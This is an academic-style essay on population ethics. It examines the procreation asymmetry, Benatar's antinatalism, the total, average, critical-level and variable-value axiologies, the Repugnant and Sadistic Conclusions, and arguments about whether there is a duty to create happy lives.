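*Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* sets out a view that relies only on comparisons between existing and never existing, but treats good and bad lives differently. Tommy's bad life is worse for him than never existing, but Eve's good life is incomparable with never existing, which means it is neither better nor worse for her, nor equally good. If this is right, the direct argument for a duty to create Eve fails because its first premise, that existing is better for her, is false.

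Nebel approaches the view by comparing two early deaths. An asteroid may hit the earth tomorrow and kill everyone. Ziggy is a zygote (or a newborn, for readers who doubt that zygotes are human beings) and Addie is twenty. If the asteroid misses, both will live to eighty. Many people think that if their futures would be happy, dying would be worse for Addie, even though Ziggy would lose twenty more years. But if their futures would contain only horrible suffering, dying seems better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it spares him twenty more years of it.

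McMahan's own theory of death accounts for the judgement about happy futures. The weaker an individual's psychological connection to a future, the more the theory discounts that future's value, and Ziggy has almost no connection to his. But the same discount would make Ziggy's escape from misery less valuable than Addie's.

Nebel explains both judgements with conditional desires. Suppose you want to scratch your nose on the condition that it itches. The desire is satisfied if your nose itches and you scratch it, frustrated if it itches and you can't scratch it, and cancelled if it doesn't itch. This desire rationally commits you, other things being equal, to preferring that "if it itches, I scratch it" be true. The statement is true whether the desire is satisfied or cancelled, so both are preferable to frustration, but nothing requires you to prefer satisfaction to cancellation. For example,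 a parent may want their children to inherit the house if the parent dies next week, without preferring dying and leaving them the house to staying alive.

The same ranking applies to goods. Something is conditionally good for you if, on some condition, one ought to want it for your sake. Frustrating a conditional good is worse for you than cancelling it, but satisfying it need not be better than cancelling it. Since one may prefer either satisfying or cancelling it, the two are incomparable. Nebel illustrates this with Parfit's example of a costless drug that only makes you want more of it. Satisfying the desire seems to leave you no better off than never having had it. Li similarly holds in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons* that nobody has a prudential reason to acquire a desire just because it would be satisfied.

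Most of what matters in Addie's life, such as carrying out her plans and using her abilities, is good for her only because she already has those plans and abilities. Addie's death would frustrate these goods, whereas Ziggy's death would mostly cancel them. If Ziggy survived but had a miserable life, Ziggy's goods would be frustrated for twenty years longer than Addie's.

Nebel extends the argument from early death to non-existence by adding that everything good for a person is good only on some condition that entails the person's existence. Pleasure, for example, may be good for a being only if it is conscious at some time, which would explain why no one regrets, for a rock's sake, that it feels no pleasure. If Eve never exists, all her goods are cancelled, so a good life that satisfied them would not be better for her than never existing. A life of pure misery would frustrate her goods,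 which is worse for her than having them cancelled. A miserable life that contains some good things is also worse than never existing, because it is worse than some possible life that has nothing good in it but less frustration, and even that life is worse than never existing.

Nebel wants to show how the view could be true and does not expect to convert simple hedonists. If pleasure is good for a being on the condition that the being is conscious, then under the definitions a conscious life with neither pleasure nor pain frustrates that good. Such a dull life seems in that respect worse than never existing, which is an awkward consequence.

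### Does the view favour having no children?

A more familiar worry is that asymmetric comparativism makes procreation wrong. Suppose an act would create a great many happy people and one miserable person. On Nebel's view, the act is worse for the miserable person and better for nobody. The same problem arises for creating a single child who will almost certainly be happy but might be miserable, and even for creating a child whose life will certainly be good but will contain some bad things.

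The objection assumes that an option is wrong, or worse, if some alternative is better in one respect and worse in none. Nebel shows that this can't be true in general if some things are incomparable. His example, with numbers for good lives, looks like this:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | Never exists |
| B | 60 | Never exists | 50 |
| C | Never exists | 50 | 60 |

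B is better than A for Ann, and it is worse for nobody because a good life is incomparable with never existing. Likewise, C is better than B for Cal and worse for nobody, and A is better than C for Ben and worse for nobody. The principle would therefore imply that all three options are wrong, and that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A.

This refutes the general principle, but a critic could keep a version about wrongness that applies only to choices between two options, where no such circle can form. The decision whether to have a particular child is often such a choice. Nebel also admits having no complete theory of population ethics that explains why the happy lives make the act permissible. Mogensen makes a related point about value in *Do not go gentle*, arguing that people who infer from the procreation asymmetry that human extinction would be desirable misunderstand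 the neutrality of adding good lives.

### Benatar on pain and pleasure

The South African philosopher David Benatar accepts something close to the inference that Nebel rejects. *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) rests on four claims:

1. It is bad when there is pain.
2. It is good when there is pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, even if nobody exists to enjoy being free of it.
4. It is not bad when there is no pleasure, unless somebody exists who misses out on it.

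Benatar concludes that any life containing even a little pain is worse for the one who lives it than never existing, however much pleasure it contains. A painless life would be neither better nor worse, but nobody has one. He argues that the four claims best explain several common judgements, including the procreation asymmetry. Another of these judgements is that we are sad for people who suffer in a foreign land but not for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. Lohmar, in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*, points out that this compares absent happiness with suffering that exists. A fairer test would be whether we are glad the island is empty for the sake of miserable people who might have lived there.

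Lohmar also finds that "good" and "bad" have two senses in the claims. Claims 1 and 2 are about how good or bad an experience is in itself. Benatar does not think non-existence is good in itself, so claim 3 must mean that the absence of pain is *better* for the person than its presence, and claim 4 must mean that the absence of pleasure is *not worse*. Pain then counts against a life when we compare it with non-existence, but pleasure does not count in its favor.

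Lohmar finds nothing that could justify this difference. Pain and pleasure count in the same way whether we consider only actual people or merely possible ones too, and whether we judge non-existence by the interests they actually have or by those they would have in the outcome in question. If Tommy's interest in avoiding pain makes non-existence better for him, Eve's interest in pleasure makes it worse for her. McMahan makes a similar objection to Benatar, who remarks that when a happy person never comes to exist, we do not regret this for that person's sake. McMahan replies that there is equally no one for whose sake we could be relieved that a miserable person never existed.

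Benatar's view also conflicts with the transitivity of "better than", as the philosopher Campbell Brown argued. On Benatar's view, never existing is better than a life with enormous pleasure and one slight pain, and that life is better than a painless life with very little pleasure. Transitivity implies that never existing is also better than the painless life, but on Benatar's view it is not.

Lohmar also describes a chain of births in which each new person suffers one unit of pain and brings three units of pleasure to their parent, who already exists. Each birth therefore looks good when it happens. But if we evaluate a million such births in advance, only the first parent's three units of pleasure count, against a million units of pain.

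Lohmar thinks these arguments count against any asymmetric account of what is better for the being, but they are weaker against Nebel's. Nebel would treat the enormously pleasant life as incomparable with never existing, so Brown's example does not apply, and neither does the chain if each life in it is good overall. Conditional goods also offer the kind of explanation that Lohmar finds missing in Benatar. Nebel must still reject Lohmar's principle that the value each of two states has for a person determines which is better for that person. Under that principle, if never existing had zero value, Eve's good life would be better than never existing. If never existing had no value at all, the principle could not make it better than Tommy's misery.

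Lohmar concludes that defenders of the procreation asymmetry should look for its basis in moral theory, such as the view that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit. But McMahan points out that this difference would only make the reason to create Eve weaker than the reason not to create Tommy, since ordinary morality recognises a reason to benefit people.

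## What do the total and average views say about each question?

A theory can yield a reason to create Eve without implying that existing is better for her, as long as it implies that the world would be better with her in it. The two simplest ways of ranking worlds are these:

- **Total view:** value of a world = number of beings × their average welfare
- **Average view:** value of a world = average welfare

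On each view, the better world is the one with the higher value. In *Population axiology*, Greaves counts everyone who ever lives, not just those alive at a particular time. The two views can rank two worlds differently only if the worlds contain different numbers of beings, so nobody can choose between the views just by thinking about how to treat people who exist anyway.

Both formulas only rank worlds. Neither settles whether existing is better for Eve than never existing, or whether an agent must press her button.

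### One more life

If ten beings each have welfare 8, their total welfare is 80 and their average is 8. Adding an eleventh being with welfare 5, without affecting the others, raises the total to 85 but lowers the average to about 7.7. The eleventh being's life is good for that being whichever formula is used, but adding that being improves the world on the total view and makes it worse on the average view.

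In general, every good life improves the world on the total view, but on the average view a good life does so only if it is better than the average life.

If ten beings are at −10 and one is added at −5, the total falls from −100 to −105, but the average rises from −10 to about −9.5. On the average view the world has improved, even though the new being is miserable and its existence helps nobody. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) quotes a version of this case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. In "Hell Three", sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less. If people ought to raise the average, they ought to have those children, a conclusion Parfit thought absurd.

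The average view has this result because it doesn't depend on where the line between good and miserable lives falls. Adding the same number to everyone's welfare, or subtracting it, doesn't change how the average view ranks any two worlds. The total view does need a zero point, which Greaves says is usually the level at which a life becomes worth living. The average view can therefore conflict with both halves of the procreation asymmetry, while the total view conflicts with only one. On the total view, adding a miserable life always makes the world worse, which agrees with the half about misery, but adding a happy life always makes the world better, which conflicts with the other half.

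### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, enough extra beings can make up for any fall in average welfare, provided the average stays above zero. For example, a world of 801 beings at 0.1 is better than a world of ten beings at 8, because its total is 80.1 rather than 80. Parfit's original statement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population whose existence would be better, although its members' lives are "barely worth living". Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* describes it as letting mass poverty substitute for quality of life.

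The Repugnant Conclusion has a counterpart for misery. The total view implies that ten awful lives are better than 1,001 lives that fall just short of being worth living. Ten beings at −10 have a total welfare of −100, while 1,001 beings at −0.1 have a total of −100.1.

Parfit pictured a barely good life as one of muzak and potatoes. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he found this too simple, because some people could live fairly well even in such conditions, perhaps by composing long poems. He suggested imagining beings psychologically much simpler than us instead. Arrhenius notes that, if animals count, the larger population could be sheep.

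### A defence of accepting it

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, using three worlds:

- **A:** one million people at 100.
- **A+:** the same million people at 101, and 99 million others at 1.
- **Z:** the same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3.

Huemer argues that A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains and the added people have good lives. Z is better than A+ because it has the same people, higher total and average welfare, and more equality. "Better than" is transitive, so Z is better than A. The argument still works if Z's total welfare is only slightly higher than A's, and the welfare of each person in Z can be as close to zero as one likes if Z's population is large enough.

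Parfit's own argument used the Mere Addition Principle, which Greaves states roughly as the claim that adding people with lives worth living, while leaving everyone else's welfare unchanged, does not make a world worse. In Parfit's version the original people gain nothing, so the principle implies only that A+ is *not worse* than A. Parfit later argued that "not worse than" is not transitive when comparisons are imprecise. For example, being a fairly successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet the first career is clearly worse than the last. One can therefore accept every step of his earlier argument without accepting its conclusion. Huemer blocks this reply by giving the original million an extra point each, which makes A+ *better* than A.

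One could still deny that "better than" is transitive. Huemer replies by supposing that, of four unrelated things, A is better than B, B is better than C, C is better than D, and D is better than A. Having A and C together should then be better than having B and D, since A is better than B and C is better than D. But having B and D should also be better than having A and C, since B is better than C and D is better than A. Each pair would be better than the other, which is impossible.

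Huemer says that the newcomers would rationally prefer A+ to A, because they would rather live at 1 than not live at all. Noncomparativists will reject that reason, since it assumes that existing is better for the newcomers than never existing. Huemer answers that even if the newcomers don't count in the comparison, A+ is still better than A because it is better for the original million. That is right about the first step, but someone who leaves the newcomers out of it will presumably also leave them out when comparing A with Z. The original million fall from 100 to 3, so A is then better than Z, even though Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A. The newcomers' absence from A therefore does matter to the argument, but anyone who relies on it must give up transitivity.

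Most people still feel strongly that Z is worse than A, and Huemer offers several reasons to distrust the feeling. People may be asking which world they would rather live in, which leaves out how many others get to live. They are also bad at imagining large numbers and at seeing what small amounts add up to. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick. It is also hard to tell a life at welfare level 2 from one at −1, so someone trying to picture a barely good life may picture a bad one.

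Huemer also suspects that we are biased in favour of people who already exist. In his example, Jon and Mary have two children, and a third would have a life well worth living but leave the parents slightly worse off. A friend says it would be better not to have a third child, which sounds reasonable. Twenty years later, at dinner with the family, the friend says it would have been better if their third child, Sally, had never been born. This sounds outrageous, although it makes the same claim in the past tense. The example gives some support to Huemer's suspicion, but the friend's later remark could be offensive to Sally without being false.

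Parfit was not persuaded by the point about large numbers. He wrote that even if we can't imagine billions of people, we understand the belief that *no* number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones. His reply shows that the belief makes sense, but not that the feeling behind it is reliable.

Parfit proposed instead that enough lives of high quality are better than any number of much less good ones, although every good life still improves the world. So one can think that the world is better with Eve in it and still reject the Repugnant Conclusion. One argument against this view lowers the quality of life by small steps, adding many more people each time to make up for the loss. Parfit thought imprecision defeats this argument, and Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that arguments of this kind are sometimes invalid, including in an important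 case in population ethics. Huemer's argument does not use small steps, however. Parfit's view seems to imply that A+ is better than Z, because only A+ contains any excellent lives. If so, one world can be worse than another even though it is more equal and has a higher total and average.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but the 29 authors do not jointly endorse the conclusion or the total view. Some of them also point out that the average view implies something similar when one adds people to a population that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose a thousand beings at zero already exist. Adding ten at 8 raises the average to about 0.08, while adding ten thousand at 0.1 raises it to about 0.09, so adding the ten thousand barely good lives is better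 on the average view. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, hold that every candidate ranking in population economics implies some repugnant conclusion in this broader sense.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

In the same population of ten beings at 8, adding one being at −10 lowers the average to about 6.4, while adding ten beings at 1 lowers it to 4.5. The average view therefore ranks adding one miserable being above adding ten happy ones. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, even when nobody else is affected. On the total view, adding the ten happy beings is better, because it brings the total to 90 rather than 70.

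A defender of the average view can reply that neither addition is an improvement. The best option is to leave the ten beings alone at 8, and creating the miserable being is only the less bad of two bad options. That reply helps a little here, but not with the ten beings at −10, where the average view implies that adding a miserable being is better than adding nobody. Arrhenius treats it as uncontroversial that adding miserable people, with no effect on anyone else, makes a population worse. The case at −10 is a more serious objection to the average view than the Sadistic Conclusion, because the defender can't say that adding the miserable being is only the less bad of two bad options.

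The average view also violates the Mere Addition Principle, as the eleventh being at 5 shows. Greaves reports that many people are willing to give up the principle on reflection, and Arrhenius says that Parfit himself came to doubt it for cases where the added people are much worse off than the rest. But it is still puzzling how adding people who are glad to be alive and harm no one could make the world worse.

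### Children and ancient Egyptians

If the average covers everyone who ever lives, it includes people who died thousands of years ago. Suppose ten people alive now have welfare 8 and are considering having a child who would have welfare 5, and the only other people who ever lived were ten ancient Egyptians. If the Egyptians had welfare 1, the average without the child is 4.5, and the child would raise it slightly. If they had welfare 8, the average is 8, and the child would lower it. The child's life and its effects on everyone else would be the same in both cases.

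Huemer quotes Parfit's objection to the average view that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". Huemer points out that averaging only over people alive at the same time wouldn't solve the problem, because the average would still depend on a remote society that exists now and has no contact with ours. The total view avoids the problem because the child adds 5 to the total whatever happened in Egypt.

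### Critical levels and variable value

Critical-level views keep the total view's additive form but set a higher standard for improving the world. One subtracts a fixed critical level from each being's welfare before adding up:

value = number of beings × (average welfare − critical level)

With a critical level of 6, the ten beings at 8 have a total value of 20. Adding the eleventh being, at 5, lowers the total to 19, so the world gets worse even though the added life is good for the one who lives it. If the critical level is high enough, a world of barely good lives has negative value and the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. A milder version still follows, because 201 lives at 6.1 have a total value of 20.1 and are therefore better than ten at 8.

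Critical-level views also imply a stronger form of the Sadistic Conclusion, in which a world of good lives can be worse than a world of torment. With a critical level of 6, ten beings at −10 have a value of −160, but 161 beings at 5 have a value of −161. Parfit thought "sadistic" an unfair name, since people who accept such a view would regret the miserable lives, but he could not see how the view could be true. Lowering the critical level makes this result less shocking but brings back something closer to the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, adds that a tiny difference in welfare can matter far too much. With a level of 6, a single life at 6.01 is better than any number of lives at 5.99, even if the difference is little more than a hangnail.

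Variable-value views are meant to behave like the total view in small populations and like the average view in large ones. In a version that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng described but did not endorse, a world's value is its average welfare multiplied by 1 + k + k² + …, with one term for each being and k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.9, the multiplier never reaches 10, however many beings there are. A world where everyone is at 0.1 therefore has a value below 1, which is always worse than the world of ten beings at 8, with its value of about 52.1.

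The value of each world in the running examples, with a critical level of 6 and k at 0.9, is as follows:

| World | Total | Average | Critical-level | Variable-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 8 | 80 | 8 | 20 | 52.1 |
| Ten at 8, one at 5 | 85 | 7.7 | 19 | 53.0 |
| Ten at 8, one at −10 | 70 | 6.4 | 4 | 43.7 |
| Ten at 8, ten at 1 | 90 | 4.5 | −30 | 39.5 |
| Ten at −10 | −100 | −10 | −160 | −65.1 |
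| Ten at −10, one at −5 | −105 | −9.5 | −171 | −65.5 |

On this variable-value view, adding the being at 5 improves the world of ten. Adding the same being to a world of a hundred beings at 8 would lower its value from about 80.0 to 79.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, on such a view, Noah's obligation to have children after the flood was much stronger than ours. The Egyptology objection therefore applies too, and the table shows that the view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

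Theodore Sider devised a variable-value view that avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. It ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each less weight than the one before. Greaves explains that, on this view, if Jim's welfare is 100 and Bob's is 20, moving 40 points from Jim to Bob makes the world worse. Sider did not accept the view. Arrhenius proved that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions will have at least one of three counterintuitive implications. Greaves notes that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives is a way out of all known theorems of this kind, which is a considerable point in favour of the total view.

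The table below shows what each view implies about adding a being without affecting anyone else. The last column assumes there is a moral reason to improve the world, which does not follow from any of the four formulas.

| View | The being's good | The world's value | Reason to create the being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Good if welfare is above zero; better than never existing only if comparativism is true | Better if welfare is above zero | Yes, for every good life |
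| Average | The same | Better if welfare is above the existing average | Only if welfare is above that average, even when the life is miserable |
| Critical-level | The same | Better if welfare is above the critical level | Only above that level; for good lives below it, a reason not to create |
| Variable-value (Ng's version) | The same | Depends on how many others there are and how well off they are | Sometimes; for the same life, yes in a small population and no in a large one |

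## If a happy life makes the world better, is there a duty to create it?

Suppose the total view is right and the world would be better with Eve in it. Whether the agent must press the button still depends on how duties relate to good outcomes. On the simplest account, maximising consequentialism, an act is wrong whenever some available alternative has a better outcome.

### What maximising implies for a couple

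Suppose a couple, each with welfare 50, could have another child with welfare 60. The extra work would bring each parent down to 45, and nobody else would gain or lose. The child adds 60 and the parents lose 10 between them, so total welfare rises by 50. If their only other option is to leave things as they are, it would be wrong not to have the child. The same goes for each further child, until one would reduce other people's welfare by more than the welfare it would have itself. The parents' reluctance matters only to the extent that it lowers their welfare.

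Eve's button offers only two options, so if pressing it is better than not pressing it, it is also best. Real couples have more options, and having a child who makes the world better may not be the best use of their time and money. If it isn't, a maximising theory gives them no duty to have the child. Kahn argues in *Is There an Obligation to Abort?* (2019) that act utilitarianism makes abortion a duty in most cases in economically developed countries. His reason, according to BioEdge's *In times of climate crisis, how many children should you have?*, is that children born in rich countries consume much more than those born in poor ones. The point about maximising holds even if Kahn's calculations are wrong.

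Greaves accepts that if adding a happy person makes the world better, there is presumably some moral reason to add them, but calls this a fairly weak implication. Other reasons, including non-moral ones, may easily override this reason. Maximising consequentialism may also be the wrong account of how duties depend on the value of outcomes.

### Prerogatives and the costs of having children

One alternative to maximising includes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative, which permits people to give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. If the couple may count their own losses at seven times their size, their loss of 10 counts as 70 against the child's 60, and they may decline to have the child. They may also have the child, because they don't have to use the permission.

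But a whole good life is an enormous benefit. A weight of seven would not excuse the couple if the child would have welfare 80, and a weight high enough to excuse them in every case might also excuse people from saving a stranger's life when the sacrifice is modest. In Eve's case the prerogative doesn't help, because the agent loses nothing by pressing the button, so there is no loss for the weight to multiply.

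Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, also appeals to the burdens of procreation, but not only to lost welfare. He defends a claim he calls Awesome Lives, that it is intrinsically good for lives of very high quality to come to exist. He suspects people resist this claim because they fear it would give them a duty to have children. That fear rests on the principle that there is nothing good about doing something unless people have a duty to do it. Chappell thinks this principle is plainly false, since people have no duty to give all they can to the global poor, yet the welfare of the poor still matters.

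Chappell argues that pregnancy alone is more demanding than giving up a kidney, and afterwards the parents must either raise the child or give it up for adoption. He thinks even people who would happily do all this have no duty to, because individuals have authority over their own bodies and central life projects. He compares this to a duty to have sex, which would be an unacceptable intrusion even on someone who would enjoy it. But not creating a miserable child is hardly ever a burden. So although there is a moral reason to create happy lives, it can be wrong to create a miserable child and permissible not to create a happy one.

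This is a good explanation of why actual couples have no duty to procreate, but as Chappell recognises, it depends on facts about human reproduction. He imagines that a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in some distant, inaccessible realm unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. His view that creating good lives is optional therefore applies to human procreation but not to creation that requires no sacrifice.

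However, the apple case may not settle whether it is wrong to ignore Eve's button. Chappell chose a case about *preventing* lives to make a fair comparison with the duty not to create miserable people, which is also a duty to refrain from something. But eating the apple stops people from existing who otherwise would have, whereas ignoring the button only fails to create someone. If preventing a good is worse than failing to produce one, a possibility McMahan raises in discussing abortion, then eating the apple could be wrong even if ignoring the button is not.

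The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* makes a more sweeping objection. It suggests that excellent lives seem good to us because they usually benefit other people, and that Awesome Lives would seem less plausible if each person lived in complete isolation. Since the realm is already cut off from us, this objection can only concern the good that the colonists do one another. The reply also notes that resources spent on creating excellent lives could instead prevent extreme suffering. That is another reason to deny a duty in practice, but it doesn't apply to the thought experiment, because leaving an apple uneaten uses no resources.

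### Can creation be optional when it costs nothing?

Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, gives another case in which creating a happy person requires no sacrifice from anyone. Dr. A has a blastocyst (an embryo a few days old), two petri dishes and a garbage can. In the first dish, the blastocyst will develop into a happy person whose life has a value of +100. In the second, it will develop into a person who lives in constant agony, with a value of −100. In the garbage can, it will not develop into a person. Bradley expects most people to agree that using the second dish would be evil. It also seems permissible for Dr. A to use either the first dish or the garbage can.

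If that judgement is right, neither prerogatives nor bodily burdens can explain it. Using the happy dish could be called supererogatory, though it differs from the usual examples, such as running into a burning building, which are optional because they demand so much. If an act is good and optional even when it demands nothing of us, the moral reason for it can't be a requiring reason.

McMahan seems to allow for reasons like this. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024), he imagines that you can ensure, without making anyone worse off, that an infant will have substantially more good in its life if it reaches thirty. He thinks there is a moral reason to do this, "even if not a duty". If there is no duty to benefit an existing infant, a duty to benefit Eve by creating her would be surprising. But refusing the infant a large benefit for no reason seems wrong,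 and Thornley's dominance principle implies that it is.

### Harming and failing to benefit

Perhaps Dr. A may use the garbage can because harming is worse than failing to benefit. Creating Tommy, whose life would be miserable, would harm him, while not creating Eve would only fail to benefit her. In McMahan's terms, both the harm and the benefit would be noncomparative.

As McMahan objected, this would only make the reason to create Eve weaker than the reason not to create Tommy, a view he calls the Weak Asymmetry. His 2024 paper develops it by ranking four reasons, from strongest to weakest, where the goods and bads at stake are equal in size:

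1. the reason not to inflict a comparative harm, such as injuring an existing person;
2. the reason not to inflict a noncomparative harm, such as creating Tommy;
3. the reason to give a comparative benefit, such as making an existing person happier;
4. the reason to give a noncomparative benefit, such as creating Eve.

McMahan thinks comparative benefits matter a good deal more than noncomparative ones, but that comparative harms matter little or no more than noncomparative ones. This ranking of benefits gives a couple a reason to put their existing children before a child they might have. It does not explain why an agent may ignore Eve's button, because even if the reason to press it is weak, there is no reason against pressing it. McMahan remarks that most people who accept a reason to create good lives recoil at the idea that it could amount to a duty when nothing opposes it.

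Weak reasons can also add up. If noncomparative benefits count for a tenth as much as comparative ones, creating eleven people with sixty good years each outweighs giving sixty more good years to someone who is about to die. In 2009 McMahan listed a conclusion of this kind among the implications of the Weak Asymmetry that are "very difficult to believe". He now accepts a version of the Weak Asymmetry as the most plausible view available, and suspects that our ordinary beliefs about procreation cannot all be true.

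Bradley rejects even the claim that harms count for more than equal benefits. Suppose bad things counted double, and you could do something that would bring you 70 units of good and 60 of bad. Your life would go better by 10, but the reasons against doing it would outweigh the reasons in favour by 120 to 70, so you ought not to do it. Bradley finds this absurd. Denying that good and bad share a common scale doesn't save the claim, because then no benefit is equal in size to any harm, and it makes no sense to say that the harm counts for more.

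The argument is strong for choices about one's own life, but less clearly so for choices about other people, because most people think it wrong to harm someone without consent to produce an equal benefit. Bradley replies that such cases involve rights over one's body, which don't depend on harm being especially bad, since even a pleasant back massage needs permission. If Bradley is right, Dr. A has as strong a reason to choose the happy dish over the garbage can as to choose the garbage can over the torture dish.

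### Goods that only cancel

A more radical view is that even if Eve's life would make the world better, such improvements give us no reason to act. McMahan notes that the procreation asymmetry is compatible with this view. But the good in a life must still be able to offset the bad, or almost every birth would be objectionable.

Take a life with 70 units of good and 30 of bad. In McMahan's terms, the good could have two functions. It has a *canceling function* if it offsets the bad, so that the 30 units no longer count against creating the life. It has a *reason-giving function* if it also counts in favour of creating the life. The possibilities are these:

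| Function of the goods | Life with 70 good, 30 bad | Life with 30 good, 70 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Canceling and reason-giving | A reason of 40 to create it | A reason of 40 not to create it |
| Canceling only | No reason either way | A reason of 40 not to create it |
| Neither | A reason of 30 not to create it | A reason of 70 not to create it |

The common view of procreation needs the middle row, while McMahan finds the last row in Benatar.

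The numbers show why McMahan calls the middle row ad hoc. If a treatment would bring an existing patient 70 units of good and 30 of bad side effects, the good cancels the bad, and the remaining 40 units are a reason to give the treatment. In procreation, the same surplus is supposed to give no reason to create a person. Li offers defenders some help by comparing the procreation asymmetry to similar asymmetries in reasons of self-interest and reasons for belief. If the same pattern turns up elsewhere, defenders have not invented it just to avoid a duty to have children, but they still have to explain it.

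Bradley also objects that this view lets an extra option change our reasons in a way that is hard to believe. Suppose we can only create X with 70 units of good and 30 of bad, or create X with neither. X will exist either way, so the ordinary rules apply and we have a reason of strength 40 to choose the better life. If we could also choose not to create X, X's existence would depend on our choice, so goods could only cancel out bads, and we would have no more reason to give X the better life than the empty one. A defender could reply that the surplus good counts when we compare two lives for X, but not when we compare a life with no life. The defender must then explain how not creating X can rank equally with both lives when one of them is better than the other.

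A good might also cancel less than its own amount of bad. McMahan finds some support for this in how people think about harming someone to benefit them. If goods cancel at half strength, the 70 units of good offset up to 35 units of bad, so creating the life is still permissible. At 40 per cent they offset only 28 of the 30 units of bad, so it is wrong to create this person, even though the life would contain more than twice as much good as bad. The reason against creating 51 such people, each with 2 units of uncancelled bad, would then have a strength of 102, greater than the reason against creating one person with 100 units of bad and no good. McMahan admits that his 2024 view may imply something like this, which is a version of Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion, though he thinks one can argue that it does not.

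### Having children for the sake of others

There could also be a duty to have children that doesn't depend on how good their lives would be for them. Smilansky argues in *Is There a Moral Obligation to Have Children?* (1995) that many people have some moral requirement to try to have children, but few have a strict obligation. Plackovic counts eight arguments in Smilansky's article in *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate* (2022). One is based on the impersonal value of another life, and others on promises between spouses, the survival of valuable traditions, and the burden that too few births would place on future generations.

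Gheaus (2015), in *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?*, argues from the last of these concerns for a collective responsibility to have enough children to prevent great harm from depopulation. In an analogy that Plackovic quotes, she describes a community that depends on wells, which volunteers have always dug and maintained for fair pay. One day nobody new wants the work, and unless the community acts, everyone will die of thirst within twenty years, including people who are now children. The members seem to have a duty to make sure some of them dig. Likewise, if people stopped having children, the last generation would grow old with nobody to produce its food or care for it. Gheaus thinks that states could then legitimately offer incentives and might even be justified in coercing people, though there would still be a significant moral objection to coercion.

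In *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson argues instead that we have no general obligation to promote happiness, so people may have children if they want them and can afford them, provided the children's prospects are decent and nobody else is harmed. This directly answers the maximiser, but Gheaus's argument relies only on a duty to help meet other people's basic needs, which Plackovic thinks hardly anyone except a committed libertarian would reject.

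The harder problem for Gheaus is how the whole group's duty could become any particular person's. By Plackovic's account, Gheaus thinks the medical risks and lost autonomy of pregnancy count heavily against an individual duty unless machines can replace the womb, and that children born out of duty might feel unloved. Plackovic answers that wanting to avoid nine months of discomfort can't outweigh someone else's interest in not dying of thirst. "Discomfort" understates the burden of pregnancy, which Chappell ranks above losing a kidney, but Plackovic may still be right in a real emergency. Such a duty would protect people who need a next generation, so it would lapse once enough children had been born, however happy the next child would be.

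## Can adding a happy being leave the world neither better nor worse?

If the world would be no better with Eve in it, an agent who ignores her button needs no excuse for failing to improve the world. Narveson's remark about making happy people suggests that adding a happy being, with no effect on others, makes the world neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this view neutrality. One argument for it starts from the idea that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone.

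### The person-affecting restriction

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz state this idea as the Person Affecting Restriction. If outcome A is better (or worse) than outcome B, then A is better (or worse) than B for at least one individual who exists in A or in B. They think most people who care only about welfare accept the restriction when the same individuals exist in both outcomes. When different individuals exist, its implications depend on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing:

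| View | Adding Eve, who has a good life | Adding Tommy, who has a miserable life |
|---|---|---|
| Comparativism | Can make the world better | Can make the world worse |
| Noncomparativism | Makes the world neither better nor worse | Makes the world neither better nor worse |
| Asymmetric comparativism | Makes the world neither better nor worse | Can make the world worse |

The restriction therefore yields neutrality about Eve only if existing is not better for her than never existing. The table uses "can" because the restriction gives only a necessary condition. The bottom row yields the procreation asymmetry only if we add that the world really is worse when the only change is a new being for whom existing is worse than never existing.

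Together, noncomparativism and the restriction have an implication that is very hard to accept. Suppose people alive now can bring about either of two futures, which are equally good for themselves. In one, everyone born later has a blissful life. In the other, the same number of people are born, but they are all different people and have hellish lives. If noncomparativism is true, a blissful life is not better for the person who lives it than never existing, and a hellish life is not worse. So the blissful future is better for nobody, and the restriction implies that it is not better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that anyone would seriously accept both noncomparativism and the restriction. Most philosophers have responded by giving up the restriction, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz keep it and reject noncomparativism.

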